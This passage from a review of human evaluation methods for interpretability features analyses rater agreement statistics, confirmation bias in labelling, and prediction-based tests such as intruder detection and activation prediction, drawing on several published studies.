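Two aspects of the design probably raised the agreement on plausibility. First, both annotators had co-written the paper that introduced these categories, so they likely had more similar ideas of a plausible connection than two outsiders would. Second, the researchers picked the 40 features to cover low, middle and high system scores, which gave the annotators clear cases at both ends. In the full set of 250 features, 80% passed all the system's tests. If 80% of the sample had passed too, the same 92.5% agreement on pass decisions would have given a kappa of about .77.

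### Nine evaluators who agreed no more than chance

Chouman and colleagues had nine evaluators for each of their two networks. They gave 315 evaluations for the face network and 297 for the classifier. Here are their results, averaged over the seven qualities, beside the plausibility ratings from the other study:

| | *From Input to Output* | Chouman and colleagues, face network | Chouman and colleagues, classifier |
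|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Scores within one point | 92.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Agreement corrected for chance | .841 (weighted kappa) | .066 (ICC) | .060 (ICC) |

The evaluators gave identical scores 32.1% of the time for both networks. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was slightly below zero for both, so the evaluators agreed about as often as they would have by chance.

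The published numbers don't support Chouman and colleagues' argument that the evaluators agreed well in practice. They are right that the ICC falls when some raters are stricter than others, even if everyone ranks the answers in the same order. But the numbers don't support their claims that experts were consistently stricter than beginners and that a difference of one point on a five-point scale is minor.

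A rate of 78% within one point is close to what guessing would produce. Suppose two raters score answers without reading them, each giving a 5 to 35% of answers, a 4 to 38%, a 3 to 20% and a 2 to 7%. Their average score would be 4.0, about the same as in the study. They would give identical scores 31% of the time and scores within one point 76% of the time.

The gap between experts and beginners is also too small to explain the low ICC. For the face network, about 46% of pairs of scores differed by one point and 22% by two or more, so the average squared gap was at least 1.3. Half of that, about 0.66, is the variance due to raters and noise. Differences between the three levels of expertise account for only about 0.05 of that 0.66, and removing them would raise the ICC from .066 to about .07. The gap was larger for the classifier, but the same calculation also gives about .07. Differences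 in strictness between individual raters could account for more, since two beginners can also differ from each other.

Differences in strictness can't explain disagreement about rankings, though. Chouman and colleagues argue that the evaluators agreed on which of the seven qualities were strongest, based on Kendall's W, which measures agreement on an order from 0 to 1. W was .260 for the face network and .083 for the classifier. Nine people ranking at random would produce an average W of about .11, so there is no sign that the evaluators agreed even on the order for the classifier.

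A better explanation is that the answers were too similar to tell apart. They all came from the same system, and the average rating for every quality was between 3.8 and 4.2. If the answers barely differ in quality, *V*<sub>features</sub> is close to zero, and so is the ICC, however careful the evaluators are. If the answers had been spread evenly from 1 to 5, with a variance of 2, the same amount of disagreement would have given an ICC of about .75 (2 / 2.66).

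The ICC alone can't show whether the answers were equally good or the evaluators couldn't see the differences. Adding some deliberately wrong answers would have shown which was true.

The two studies also asked different kinds of question. Annotators in From Input to Output checked a specific claim against evidence, while Chouman and colleagues asked for opinions on broad qualities such as trustworthiness, a word people may understand differently. Judging a dashboard from scratch falls somewhere between these, since the rater has evidence but has to come up with the claim. Neither study shows how far people agree on that task.

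Reliability rises slowly with more evaluators when agreement is this low. For the face network, the average of all nine evaluators had an ICC of only .377, and reaching .75 would take about 43 evaluators per answer.

### Why the early studies can't say how far raters agreed

Most of the studies that founded the practice could not have reported agreement between raters, because they didn't collect two independent scores for the same feature. Bricken and colleagues had one rater. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, two authors inspected the features together and gave one set of answers. In the Gated SAE study, each of the 342 features went to a single rater. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept a similar design for the JumpReLU comparison.

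The SoLU study came closest to measuring agreement between raters. Elhage and colleagues reported how many neurons each annotator accepted and found that one was stricter than the other two. But acceptance rates don't show whether annotators accepted the same neurons. Two annotators who each accepted a random 60% of neurons would agree on only about 52% of all neurons.

A team that can collect only 342 ratings gets the most precise average by having one rater score each of 342 different features. A second rating of the same feature reduces only the rater's error, while a rating of a new feature also reduces the error from sampling too few features.

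In the Gated SAE study, the spread in the differences within pairs reflects both real variation between features and raters' errors, and no one can tell how much comes from each. If most of it is error, clearer instructions would make the next study more sensitive with almost no extra work, but if most of it is variation between features, only a larger sample will help.

All else being equal, the number of features needed to detect a given difference between dictionaries is proportional to 1/ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. At an ICC of .84, a study needs about 1.2 times as many features as it would with perfectly reliable raters. At an ICC of .066, it needs about 15 times as many.

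Researchers can estimate how far raters agree by having a second person independently rate a random sample of the features. A sample of 40 takes 40 to 80 minutes, at one to two minutes per feature, and is enough to estimate kappa to within about .2. With 160 features, the margin falls to about .1.

Researchers should also compare the raters' written explanations. If one rater types "politics" and another types "plural nouns", but both choose "Yes", every measure in this section counts that as perfect agreement.

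## How raters come to confirm the concept they expect

Most rating protocols make it easy for raters to confirm the concept they expect. The rater reads a set of examples, thinks of a concept that fits them, and then scores how well the concept fits the same examples. Bricken and colleagues' rubric follows this order, and so does *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, whose authors served as raters. Showing examples from the whole activation range, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did, gives the rater better evidence, but the rater still scores the concept on the examples that suggested it. Two raters can therefore agree on a label because they made the same mistake.

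Judging a concept on the same sentences that suggested it is like testing a model on its training data. Suppose that a rater could notice any of 50 unrelated properties of a sentence, such as a date, a quotation or a military topic, and that each occurs in 10% of sentences. In a random set of ten sentences, any one property has a 7% chance of appearing at least three times, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is 97%. A rater who looks for something that several sentences share will therefore nearly always find one, even in random sentences.

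### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Take an invented feature that fires on the names of rivers, but only in reports of floods. A rating might go like this:

1. The rater reads 20 snippets in which the Danube bursts its banks, the Ganges floods a village, and so on.
2. The shading falls on the river names, so the rater types "names of rivers".
3. The rater goes back over the page and finds a river in all 20 snippets.
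4. The rater gives full marks for fit.

The label "names of rivers" is too broad because the feature doesn't activate on "a cruise down the Danube", but the rater can't see this because that text never appears on the page. "Place names" would also fit all 20 snippets. Bricken and colleagues' rubric penalizes vague labels, but a rater could avoid that penalty by choosing "names of rivers", which is specific but still wrong.

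Now suppose that the feature fires on any place name in a flood report, and that 5% of its firings are on streets. The label "rivers in flood" is then too narrow. The page can reveal this error because the feature's firings on streets can appear there, but 20 random examples will include no street 36% of the time. If one does appear, the rater may dismiss it as noise, which is common in real dashboards, or widen the label to "places". A rater can always easily widen a label to fit another example, but nothing on the page shows when the label has become too broad.

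A label can also be wrong in both directions, as when a rater writes "politics" for a feature that fires on plural nouns.

### The positive test strategy

Psychologists studied this kind of reasoning long before anyone rated features. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 young adults that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They had to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and he told them whether each one followed it. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and be told yes, but the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one, and nine announced two or more wrong rules.

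Many psychologists took results like this as evidence of "confirmation bias", a general tendency to look for support and avoid refutation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that a positive test strategy explains much of this behavior better. People tend to test cases that they expect, or already know, to have the property they are interested in. Such tests can still prove them wrong. If the rule had been "even numbers in increasing order", someone who believed in "increasing numbers" would have proposed 3, 5, 7 and learned that it didn't fit. The strategy failed in Wason's task because the popular guesses were narrower than the rule, so every triple that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out that a person can solve the task without deliberately trying to disprove anything.

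A rater has two kinds of positive test available, and they catch opposite errors:

| Test | Label too broad | Label too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Read text on which the feature fired | Cannot reveal the error | Can reveal it |
| Type new text that fits the label | Can reveal it | Cannot reveal the error |

Most dashboards show only examples chosen by the feature's activations, so a rater cannot see that a label is too broad. Wason's participants, by contrast, chose their own tests and could not see that their guesses were too narrow. On a site with a text box, such as Neuronpedia, the rater can also type a sentence that fits the label, like one about a cruise on the Danube, and find that the feature does not fire.

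Positive tests are often the sensible choice, because most features are rare. If a concept occurs in one snippet out of 10,000, then 100 random snippets on which the feature did not activate have only about a 1% chance of containing it, so they would be consistent with almost any label. Raters go wrong when they take a label's success on one kind of test as evidence against an error that only the other kind could reveal.

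### One neuron, three readings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* reports how often people see patterns where there are none. The researchers gave BERT 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. BERT summarised each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. Neuron 221 already had two readings, song titles and historical events, and the novels added a third, because its top sentences there described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

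To find out how common this was, they showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, marking whether it contained a pattern and which sentences showed it. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set was random.

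| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Counting each annotator's judgement separately, people reported a pattern in 33% of judgements of random sets. Some of these patterns may be real, since some topics can be more common than others in a collection of text, but none of them is evidence about a neuron. Patterns in the random sets were also weaker, covering an average of 5.1 sentences out of ten, compared with 6.8 for neurons. Neither average would have met the 80% rule that Elhage and colleagues used for their SoLU neurons.

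A second annotator helped catch imagined patterns in the random sets, because two people seldom imagined a pattern in the same set. The counts imply a kappa of about .14 for random sets and .70 for neuron sets. But a second annotator would not have protected against the main problem, which was that a neuron's pattern changed with the collection the sentences came from. Both annotators usually agreed that a neuron's top sentences had a pattern, and they were right about those sentences.

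Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, although nobody would expect a random direction to stand for a concept. The researchers attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentence furthest along any direction tends to have similar sentences near it, which fill up the rest of the top ten. They found that top sentences were more like each other's nearest neighbours in sets with a pattern than in sets without one (p = .0004). This supports their explanation but doesn't show how much of each pattern it accounts for.

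A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly in the top tens. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The changing patterns persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1%, or even 10%, of sentences.

The researchers list annotator error as another cause. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 directions, often seeing several in the same direction. The researchers suggest that some patterns may come more from the annotator's "(overactive) imagination" than from the sentences.

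The study is small, and its figure of 2.5 patterns per neuron may rest on few cases. The results table covers only five to eight neuron sets from each collection, so it is unclear how many neurons the annotators read on all four collections. The study also looked at whole sentences in an older model, while dictionary features fire on single tokens. Its finding that annotators saw patterns in 33% of random sets therefore suggests that dashboard readers could make the same mistake, but does not estimate how often they do.

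An interpretation can also stop fitting when people see more excerpts from the same collection. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) examined a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that OpenAI had listed as "possibly monosemantic". They took 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of its activations, used a program to sort them into five groups by meaning, and had a language model label each group. The labels included quantities, time periods and indefinite articles.

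They then had seven people label the groups for eight features and neurons and rate how well each set of five labels belonged together, from 0 to 1. One polysemantic neuron got 0.40 from people and 0.38 from the automated measure. A rater using this layout has to write five hypotheses before giving a verdict, which makes it harder to settle on the first one. Nobody rated the same features from an ordinary page, so it is unknown whether the layout changes verdicts.

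### The coffee feature and the coffin

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues on a public model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used SAEs for all 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. The study had no human raters, so its results are about labels. But a language model, o4-mini, had written those labels from text on which the features fired, so it faced the same problem as a person with a dashboard.

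Early results in the reproduction supported the label "mentions of coffee and related terms" for a feature in layer 18. The feature fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it missed "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema". Its activation rose steadily across four groups of test sentences, from unrelated to clearly about coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

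Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before. A feature with a label about Morocco likewise fired on "mor" in "morsel" and "morals".

A careful rater could easily have made the same mistake. If 2% of the feature's firings came from coffins (an invented figure), a page of 20 random examples would include none of them about two times out of three. A rater who then typed in sentences about coffee would see the feature fire on them. The test that revealed the mistake used a word that did not fit the label, and a person following the positive test strategy has no particular reason to try such a word.

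The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" alone, but did fire on "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee features from layer 18 and chose ten terms to suit each label. If the labels distinguished the features, the matching feature should have scored highest on each list. It did so on only two of the five lists, and chance alone would give one.

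Ronge and colleagues conclude that no one can tell from a description alone whether a feature will behave as described. They warn that impressive examples encourage confirmation bias in the research, because readers see the successes and underestimate how many features are hard to interpret. They recommend paying less attention to what a feature represents and more to whether people can predict how changing it affects the output, much as regulators approve drugs based on evidence from patients without knowing every mechanism.

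Their own examples are also hand-picked, as they acknowledge, so the study gives no failure rate. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if people want to rely on features for safety. That is a fair argument against trusting an untested label, but it doesn't show that most labels are wrong.

### When the label comes first

Raters increasingly score labels written by a language model. They no longer form the hypothesis themselves, but they and the model may still use the same kind of example. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier human studies for asking only whether an explanation matched the inputs that activated a neuron most, a test that a label written from those inputs will tend to pass. The paper's method instead estimates how well the explanation describes the neuron's activations across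 all inputs.

A ready-made label can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. The two annotators in *From Input to Output* judged the system's finished interpretations, so their close agreement with the system does not show whether they would have arrived at the same interpretations themselves.

Kim and colleagues observed anchoring directly in a very small study. Three experts each spent about two hours judging features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the screen showed 20 activating examples and explanations from three language models, with phrases grouped where the explanations agreed. Two experts read the examples first and formed their own hypotheses. The third read the grouped phrases first, and later reversed three judgements.

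In one of these cases, the third expert read the word "missing", looked for it in the examples, found few matches and rejected the explanations. On a closer look, the expert saw the same idea in wordings such as "citation omitted" and accepted the explanations. Anchoring on the word led the expert to search too literally and wrongly reject the explanations, the opposite of what confirmation bias would predict.

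The study could hardly have caught experts wrongly accepting an explanation, because only the features that an expert rejected went on to a later stage for a second look. If a label had persuaded the third expert to accept a bad explanation, no later judgement would have corrected it.

Raters who start from someone else's label are not always misled. One of the other two experts could not find a concept in a feature's examples, so the expert borrowed "careful examination of records" from the grouped phrases and went back to the examples to check it. The expert found several mismatches and rejected the label. Kim and colleagues still recommend that software make people read the evidence before seeing any explanation.

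None of these studies gave the same features to two groups of raters, one with labels and one without, so the size of the anchoring effect is unknown. Such an experiment could be small. If raters accepted 50% of features without a label and 65% with one, about 170 ratings in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Studies of network units have shown that annotators find patterns in random text, that some do so far more readily than others, and that one expert misjudged three features after reading labels first. We can only infer from general psychology, such as experiments with puzzles like Wason's, that raters stop looking once they have a hypothesis, explain away exceptions to it, or would type only confirming text into a text box. These findings may not fully apply to experienced raters, who know that units are often polysemantic and may look for exceptions. One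 expert in Kim and colleagues' study asked for a text box to test interpretations, but the study doesn't show what that expert would have typed.

### Labels that survive

Examples can strongly support a concept even when the rater checks it against the same examples that suggested it. If 1% of text is about volcanoes, 20 unrelated snippets will practically never all be about volcanoes, however hard the rater looks for a pattern. A rare, specific concept that fits every example is therefore almost certainly connected with the feature on that kind of text. Reusing the examples is a bigger problem for claims about the concept's exact boundaries. "References to coffee", for example, helped identify what the "coff" feature responds to but did not describe it accurately.

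Several labels also held up when Ronge and colleagues tested them on new text. A feature for "would have" and similar expressions fired most strongly on "have" after "would" and less strongly on "could have". Amplifying it filled the model's answers with conditional sentences, even in an answer about photosynthesis. A feature for regret and sadness fired on "grief" and "sorrow", and amplifying it made the model respond with a melancholy story to a prompt about the best thing that ever happened to someone. A feature for lists passed the same kinds of tests.

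The BERT researchers also found that some directions keep their meaning when the text changes. They checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened in all four text collections for 1.9% of pairs of words and neurons. By chance, it would happen for 1.7% of pairs in any one collection, and almost never in all four.

Kim and colleagues' experts also rejected some of what they saw. When a program extended their judgements to all 16,384 features, 45% to 51% counted as well explained. One of the authors later built a reference set of 233 features, consulting a language model's reasons before settling each label. The experts' sessions identified 67% to 87% of the features in this set labelled as having no coherent pattern. A rule based only on automated scores identified 10% of them and classed most of the rest as well explained.

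## Tests that check a rater's reading against new examples

Raters who score a label on the examples that suggested it will almost always find that it fits. New examples can show that the label is wrong, because researchers can run each text through the model to see whether the feature fires. If raters have to predict the result first, a wrong reading lowers their score.

Researchers have used the same idea to test visual explanations of image classifiers. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw an image with four possible predictions, each with its own explanation, and picked the prediction they thought was correct. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. One worry was that participants might pick the right answer from the class names alone. Similarly, a good score on a test of a feature is evidence about the feature only if raters had no easier way to get it.

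### Predicting where a feature fires

In activation prediction, people say whether a feature fires on text they haven't seen before:

1. The rater reads activating examples and writes a label, or gets a label that someone else wrote.
2. The rater reads new texts with no highlighting. The feature fires on some of them.
3. The rater marks the texts on which the feature should fire.
4. The researchers compare the answers with the real activations. The score is the share of texts that the rater got right.

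For each feature, the three annotators in *C²R* read 15 activating examples, summarized them in a sentence of at most 30 words, and listed which of 15 unseen texts they expected to activate the feature.

The researchers print a sample set of 15 texts for a feature with the label "words describing round or circular shapes". Six of the texts contain "round" or "circular". Five of these describe shapes, including a silver bezel, a buried crater and a flying disc, and the sixth mentions the "eleventh round" of a racing series. Suppose, using an invented answer key, that the feature fires on all six because it responds to the word "round" in any sense, and that a rater marks only the five about shapes. The rater scores 14 out of 15, or 93%, and the one miss shows that the label leaves out other senses of "round".

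The score a rater can get without understanding the feature depends on the mix of texts. A rater who flips a coin gets 50% on average, but in this example a rater who marks nothing gets 60%, because nine of the 15 texts have nothing to do with roundness. A score of 93% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Researchers should either use equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts or report false positives and false negatives separately.

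This test can expose labels that are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. GPT-5 labeled it as third-person verbs ending in "-s". That label would seem to fit a list of film titles, but the feature did not activate at all on a new sentence about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report. A rater who relied on the label would have predicted activation.

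### Five clinicians and 30 passages

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) ran an activation test with five clinicians who work with Doctolib, the company that employs both researchers. The researchers trained SAEs on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent whole passages of medical text, so each feature fires on a passage rather than a token. A language model wrote a description of each feature. The clinicians read a description and a passage and rated whether the feature would fire, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 4 ("Definitely yes").

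The test had 30 features and 30 passages, half of which were activating. The average of the five experts' ratings gave the right answer for 27 passages (90%). In all three errors, the feature fired on a passage where the experts thought it wouldn't. Because there were so few passages, the 95% interval is wide, from about 74% to 97%.

This result doesn't show that clinicians understand 90% of the features, partly because Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 they tested from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores. They scored 2,379 features in their main dictionary, so if the 60 came from there, they were the top 2.5% by score.

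Averaging also hides how well each expert did. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Individual scores would show whether a single clinician could use the descriptions reliably.

Finally, the test used only clear cases. A passage counted as activating only if the feature was among the 20 strongest of the 64 or more that could be active on it, and as non-activating only if the feature was completely off. This left out the passages in between, where the descriptions were least reliable. In the automated version, the language model's predictions were less confident for lower-ranked features.

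The automated results for all the scored features were much weaker. On new passages from the medical collection used in training, the correlation between the language model's predictions and the real activations averaged .44, compared with .81 for the pooled experts on the selected features. On five other collections it was between .23 and .33. The gap shows that a result from the top 60 features is weak evidence about the rest. It doesn't show that experts outperform language models, because the two groups judged different features and the correlations were calculated differently.

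### Finding the intruder

Activation prediction tests the label and the feature together, so a rater may fail either because the feature is incoherent or because a coherent feature is hard to put into words. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the label.

This kind of test comes from work on topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into topics by how often they occur together. Each topic is a list of words, and someone has to decide whether it makes sense. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) took a topic's five most probable words, added one that was improbable there but common in another topic, shuffled them, and asked people to find the intruder. People can easily find it when the topic is coherent, but otherwise they have to guess and are right about one time in six. The study found that the models best at predicting new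 text did not always have the most coherent topics, much as a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee readable features. Other researchers later used the test on word embeddings.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted it to dictionary features. They replaced the words with snippets of 32 tokens, because many features fire on several tokens in a row:

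1. Choose one of the ten deciles of the feature's activations at random.
2. Draw four activating snippets from that decile and highlight the firing tokens.
3. Add a snippet on which other features fire but this one doesn't, and highlight random tokens in it so that the highlighting doesn't give it away.
4. Shuffle the five snippets. The rater picks the intruder, and the score is the share of rounds in which the rater is right. Guessing gives 20%.

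Here is an invented round:

1. After the **drought**, half the maize was gone.
2. **Blight** reached every potato field in the county.
3. She signed the **lease** on Tuesday morning.
4. **Locusts** stripped the wheat in two days.
5. An early **frost** killed the blossom.

The rater picks 3 and gets a point. If the rater is right in 9 of 12 rounds, the feature scores 75%. The rater never has to decide whether to label the feature "crop failure" or "threats to farming".

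Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. About a third of the features scored over 80% and one in seven scored under 30%. Most features got 10 to 20 rounds, so individual scores are imprecise. With 15 rounds, a feature whose true score is 65% will often score 12 points higher or lower.

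Weak activations were harder to interpret than strong ones. Accuracy in the lowest decile was up to 20 points below that in the highest, but still well above 20%, and accuracy for the most interpretable features stayed above 75% throughout. This is some evidence against the view that weak activations are mostly noise, as critics of top examples suspected.

### A feature with two meanings can pass

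The intruder test is less good at detecting polysemantic features than it looks. Suppose that a feature fires equally often on cheese and on chess, and that the rater spots every pattern perfectly. The four activating snippets can split in three ways:

| Split of the four snippets | How often | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All on one subject | 12.5% | 100% |
| Three on one, one on the other | 50% | 50% |
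| Two on each | 37.5% | 100% |

If three of the feature's snippets are alike and the fourth is different, the rater has to guess between the fourth and the intruder. If the four form two matching pairs, the intruder is the only snippet without a partner, so the rater finds it easily. The feature scores 75% on average.

In an intruder test, a rater sees four snippets that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the one that doesn't. Suppose the rater recognizes any meaning that snippets share and guesses among the snippets that match no other. A feature with two clear meanings would then score at least 75% on average, with the lowest score when both meanings are equally common. If 90% of its firings are on cheese and 10% on chess, it scores 85%, which would put it in Paulo and Belrose's top group, "very high". With three equally common meanings, the score is 56%. So the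 human average of 65% could come from features with one blurred meaning or from features with two or three sharp ones. Researchers could tell these apart by looking at which snippet raters picked when they were wrong, since errors on a feature with several sharp meanings would mostly be snippets whose meaning no other snippet shared.

The calculation assumes that both meanings activate the feature equally strongly. If cheese causes strong activations and chess weak ones, all four snippets in a round will usually share a subject, because they come from the same decile, and the feature will score close to 100%.

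Paulo and Belrose ran a variant in which all five snippets activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature had a single meaning and was simply on or off, raters could find the odd one out only by chance, or 20% of the time. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, found a snippet from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time, so Paulo and Belrose rule out the idea that most features are both monosemantic and simply on or off. When one strong snippet was placed among four weak ones, the model found it only about 13% of the time, perhaps because the strong snippet looked like the clearest example of the pattern and the model picked a vaguer one instead. No human raters took part in this variant.

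### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers developed a similar test with two options. The rater sees reference images that activate a unit strongly, usually beside others that don't, and then picks which of two new images activates the unit. For example, if the reference images show snail shells and spiral staircases, and the new ones show a curled fern and a brick wall, the correct answer is the fern. Raters who guess at random are right 50% of the time on average.

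In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used this kind of test to compare two kinds of reference image. People were right 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images optimised to activate the unit. Many researchers had expected the synthetic images to help more, and asking people how clear the images seemed would not have shown which kind did.

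Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then used the test to compare the nine vision models described earlier. *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* is based on more than 130,000 human responses. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the 2014 network with the cat-and-car neuron, although several were much larger and more accurate. The score is the percentage of right answers, so the researchers could compare models without worrying that one group of raters was stricter than another, the main weakness of scales like 1 to 5.

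Collecting so many responses is expensive, and later researchers have mostly tried to do without people. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human choice with a computed measure of how similar the images look. Paulo and Belrose tried the same with text, using a small model to embed each snippet and checking whether a new activating snippet lay closer to the other activating snippets than to non-activating ones. The results correlated only .48 with people's intruder scores, probably because the small model can't interpret the highlighting and so compares whole snippets instead of the tokens on which the feature fires.

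*SAEExplainer* applied the two-way choice to text, still with human judges. For each of 50 features, three annotators read an anonymised explanation and two texts, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it at all, and chose the one more likely to activate it. They chose correctly for 43.67 of the 50 features on average. The two texts were similar in meaning, so a vague idea of the topic was not enough to choose correctly.

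### Checking a language model's answers

Most researchers now use these tests to show that a language model can replace human raters, but the numbers they report can be hard to compare.

In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini matched the annotators on 97.3% of answers, but the correlation between their scores was only .74. Both figures can be right because the first compares single answers and the second compares scores for whole features. The annotators gave 450 answers each and differed from GPT-5-mini on 10, 15 and 11 of them, an average of 12. The correlation uses 30 pairs of scores, one pair for each feature, and each score is the number of texts out of 15 that the judge got right.

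Whenever the annotator and the model disagree about a text, one of them is right and the other wrong. Suppose that the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features. Then 12 of the 30 pairs of scores differ by one answer, and the average squared gap, *d*, is 12/30, or 0.4. If both judges have the same average and the same spread of scores, the correlation is:

$$r = 1 - \frac{d}{2s^2}$$

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores across features, in answers out of 15. For the same rate of matching answers, the correlation is .98 if *s* is 3 and .75 if *s* is 0.9. When features barely differ in score, one mismatched answer can change their order. The real scores probably varied little, because the features were mostly easy to predict. The automated scores averaged about 92% for most of the SAEs, or nearly 14 out of 15.

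Among the three annotators, too, more matches did not mean a higher correlation. The one with the most matches (97.8%) had a correlation of .74, while another with slightly fewer (97.6%) had .86. So GPT-5-mini is a good substitute for people when predicting single texts, but a much less certain one when ranking features. Its reliability for averages over 128 features, which the researchers used to compare SAEs, falls somewhere between, because stray answers partly cancel out.

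Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*. They gave human annotators and GPT-4o 100 features, with the same activating contexts and instructions. Both sorted the features into "low-level", "high-level" and "undiscernible" and rated them from 1 to 5. Their category totals were nearly identical, and most pairs of ratings were less than two points apart.

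Identical totals don't show that people and GPT-4o put the same features in each category. The ratings are also hard to interpret because features from this type of SAE averaged above 4.4 out of 5. Suppose both judges gave 60% of features a 5, 25% a 4, 10% a 3 and 5% a 2, which averages 4.4. Even if one judge's ratings were shuffled at random, about 80% of the pairs would still be within a point of each other. Nobody predicted anything about new text either, so people and GPT-4o could have agreed on the same wrong readings.

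Paulo and Belrose have better evidence, because people and models did the same task and either could be wrong. Across the 56 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's intruder scores correlated with the human scores at .84. Scores from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B correlated at .64, and it was right only 27% of the time. Two people's scores on the same 40 features correlated at .87, though with only three to five rounds per feature. Claude's scores correlated at .86 with one person's and .69 with the other's.

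The people usually scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose see this as good news, since it suggests that language models aren't finding contorted patterns that no person could see. Part of the gap may come from memory, because a person could remember a feature from an earlier round, while Claude started afresh each time. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features to limit this, but couldn't rule it out.

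They also compared the human intruder scores with two automated scores that depend on a written explanation. In "detection", an automated form of activation prediction, a language model uses the explanation to predict which snippets activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Human intruder scores correlated at .50 with detection and .69 with fuzzing. A feature that people can easily tell apart from others may therefore still get a poor detection score, for example because its explanation is bad.

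Paulo and Belrose take this kind of problem as a reason to do without explanations, but Bouchacourt and Brison's results favor using them. Their language model predicted activations better from a written description (.44) than from raw examples (.31), and different models agreed with each other more when they used descriptions. The model was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and may have struggled to find what five medical passages and five short questions had in common, but a person may struggle with that too. Explanations add errors, but they save the judge from having to find the pattern again for each new text.

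### Making crowd ratings cheaper and less noisy

All of these tests use a handful of texts per feature. Most possible inputs have nothing to do with either the feature or the label, so crowdworkers who test how well the label fits across all inputs spend most of their time saying "no". Oikarinen and colleagues tackled this problem in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

One part of their solution is importance sampling. They show raters informative inputs much more often than random sampling would, then weight the ratings to correct for this. In an invented example, a unit has the label "zebras", and a program flags 100 of 10,000 images as likely to matter. A random sample of 100 images would contain about one flagged image, so the researchers instead show raters 50 flagged images and 50 others. Each flagged image shown then stands for two images in the collection,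 and each of the others stands for 198.

If raters see zebras in 40 of the 50 flagged images and in none of the 50 others, these 100 ratings give an estimate of 80 zebra images in the whole collection. If a careless rater also reports a zebra in one of the other 50, the estimate jumps to 278. Importance sampling saves money but makes the estimate more sensitive to rating mistakes, so it needs a way to handle noisy raters.

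The usual way to handle rater errors is to ask several people about each image and take a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues instead combine the answers with a Bayesian method, which starts from how likely the image was to show the concept before anyone answered. Suppose that raters are right 90% of the time. If a flagged image has an 80% chance of showing a zebra, a single "yes" raises the probability to 97%, so one rating is enough. If an image has a 1% chance, one "yes" raises it only to 8%, two to 45% and three to 88%. A majority vote would treat the two images the same way. The researchers report that the Bayesian method and importance sampling each reduced the number of ratings they needed for a given accuracy, importance sampling by more than a factor of ten.

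The study used vision models, where a crowdworker can see at a glance whether a picture contains a zebra. Text takes longer to read, and the concept may be harder to recognize, such as "the start of a legal citation". The sampling method would still apply to text, but the raters would probably be less reliable and the savings smaller.

### What raters can still get past

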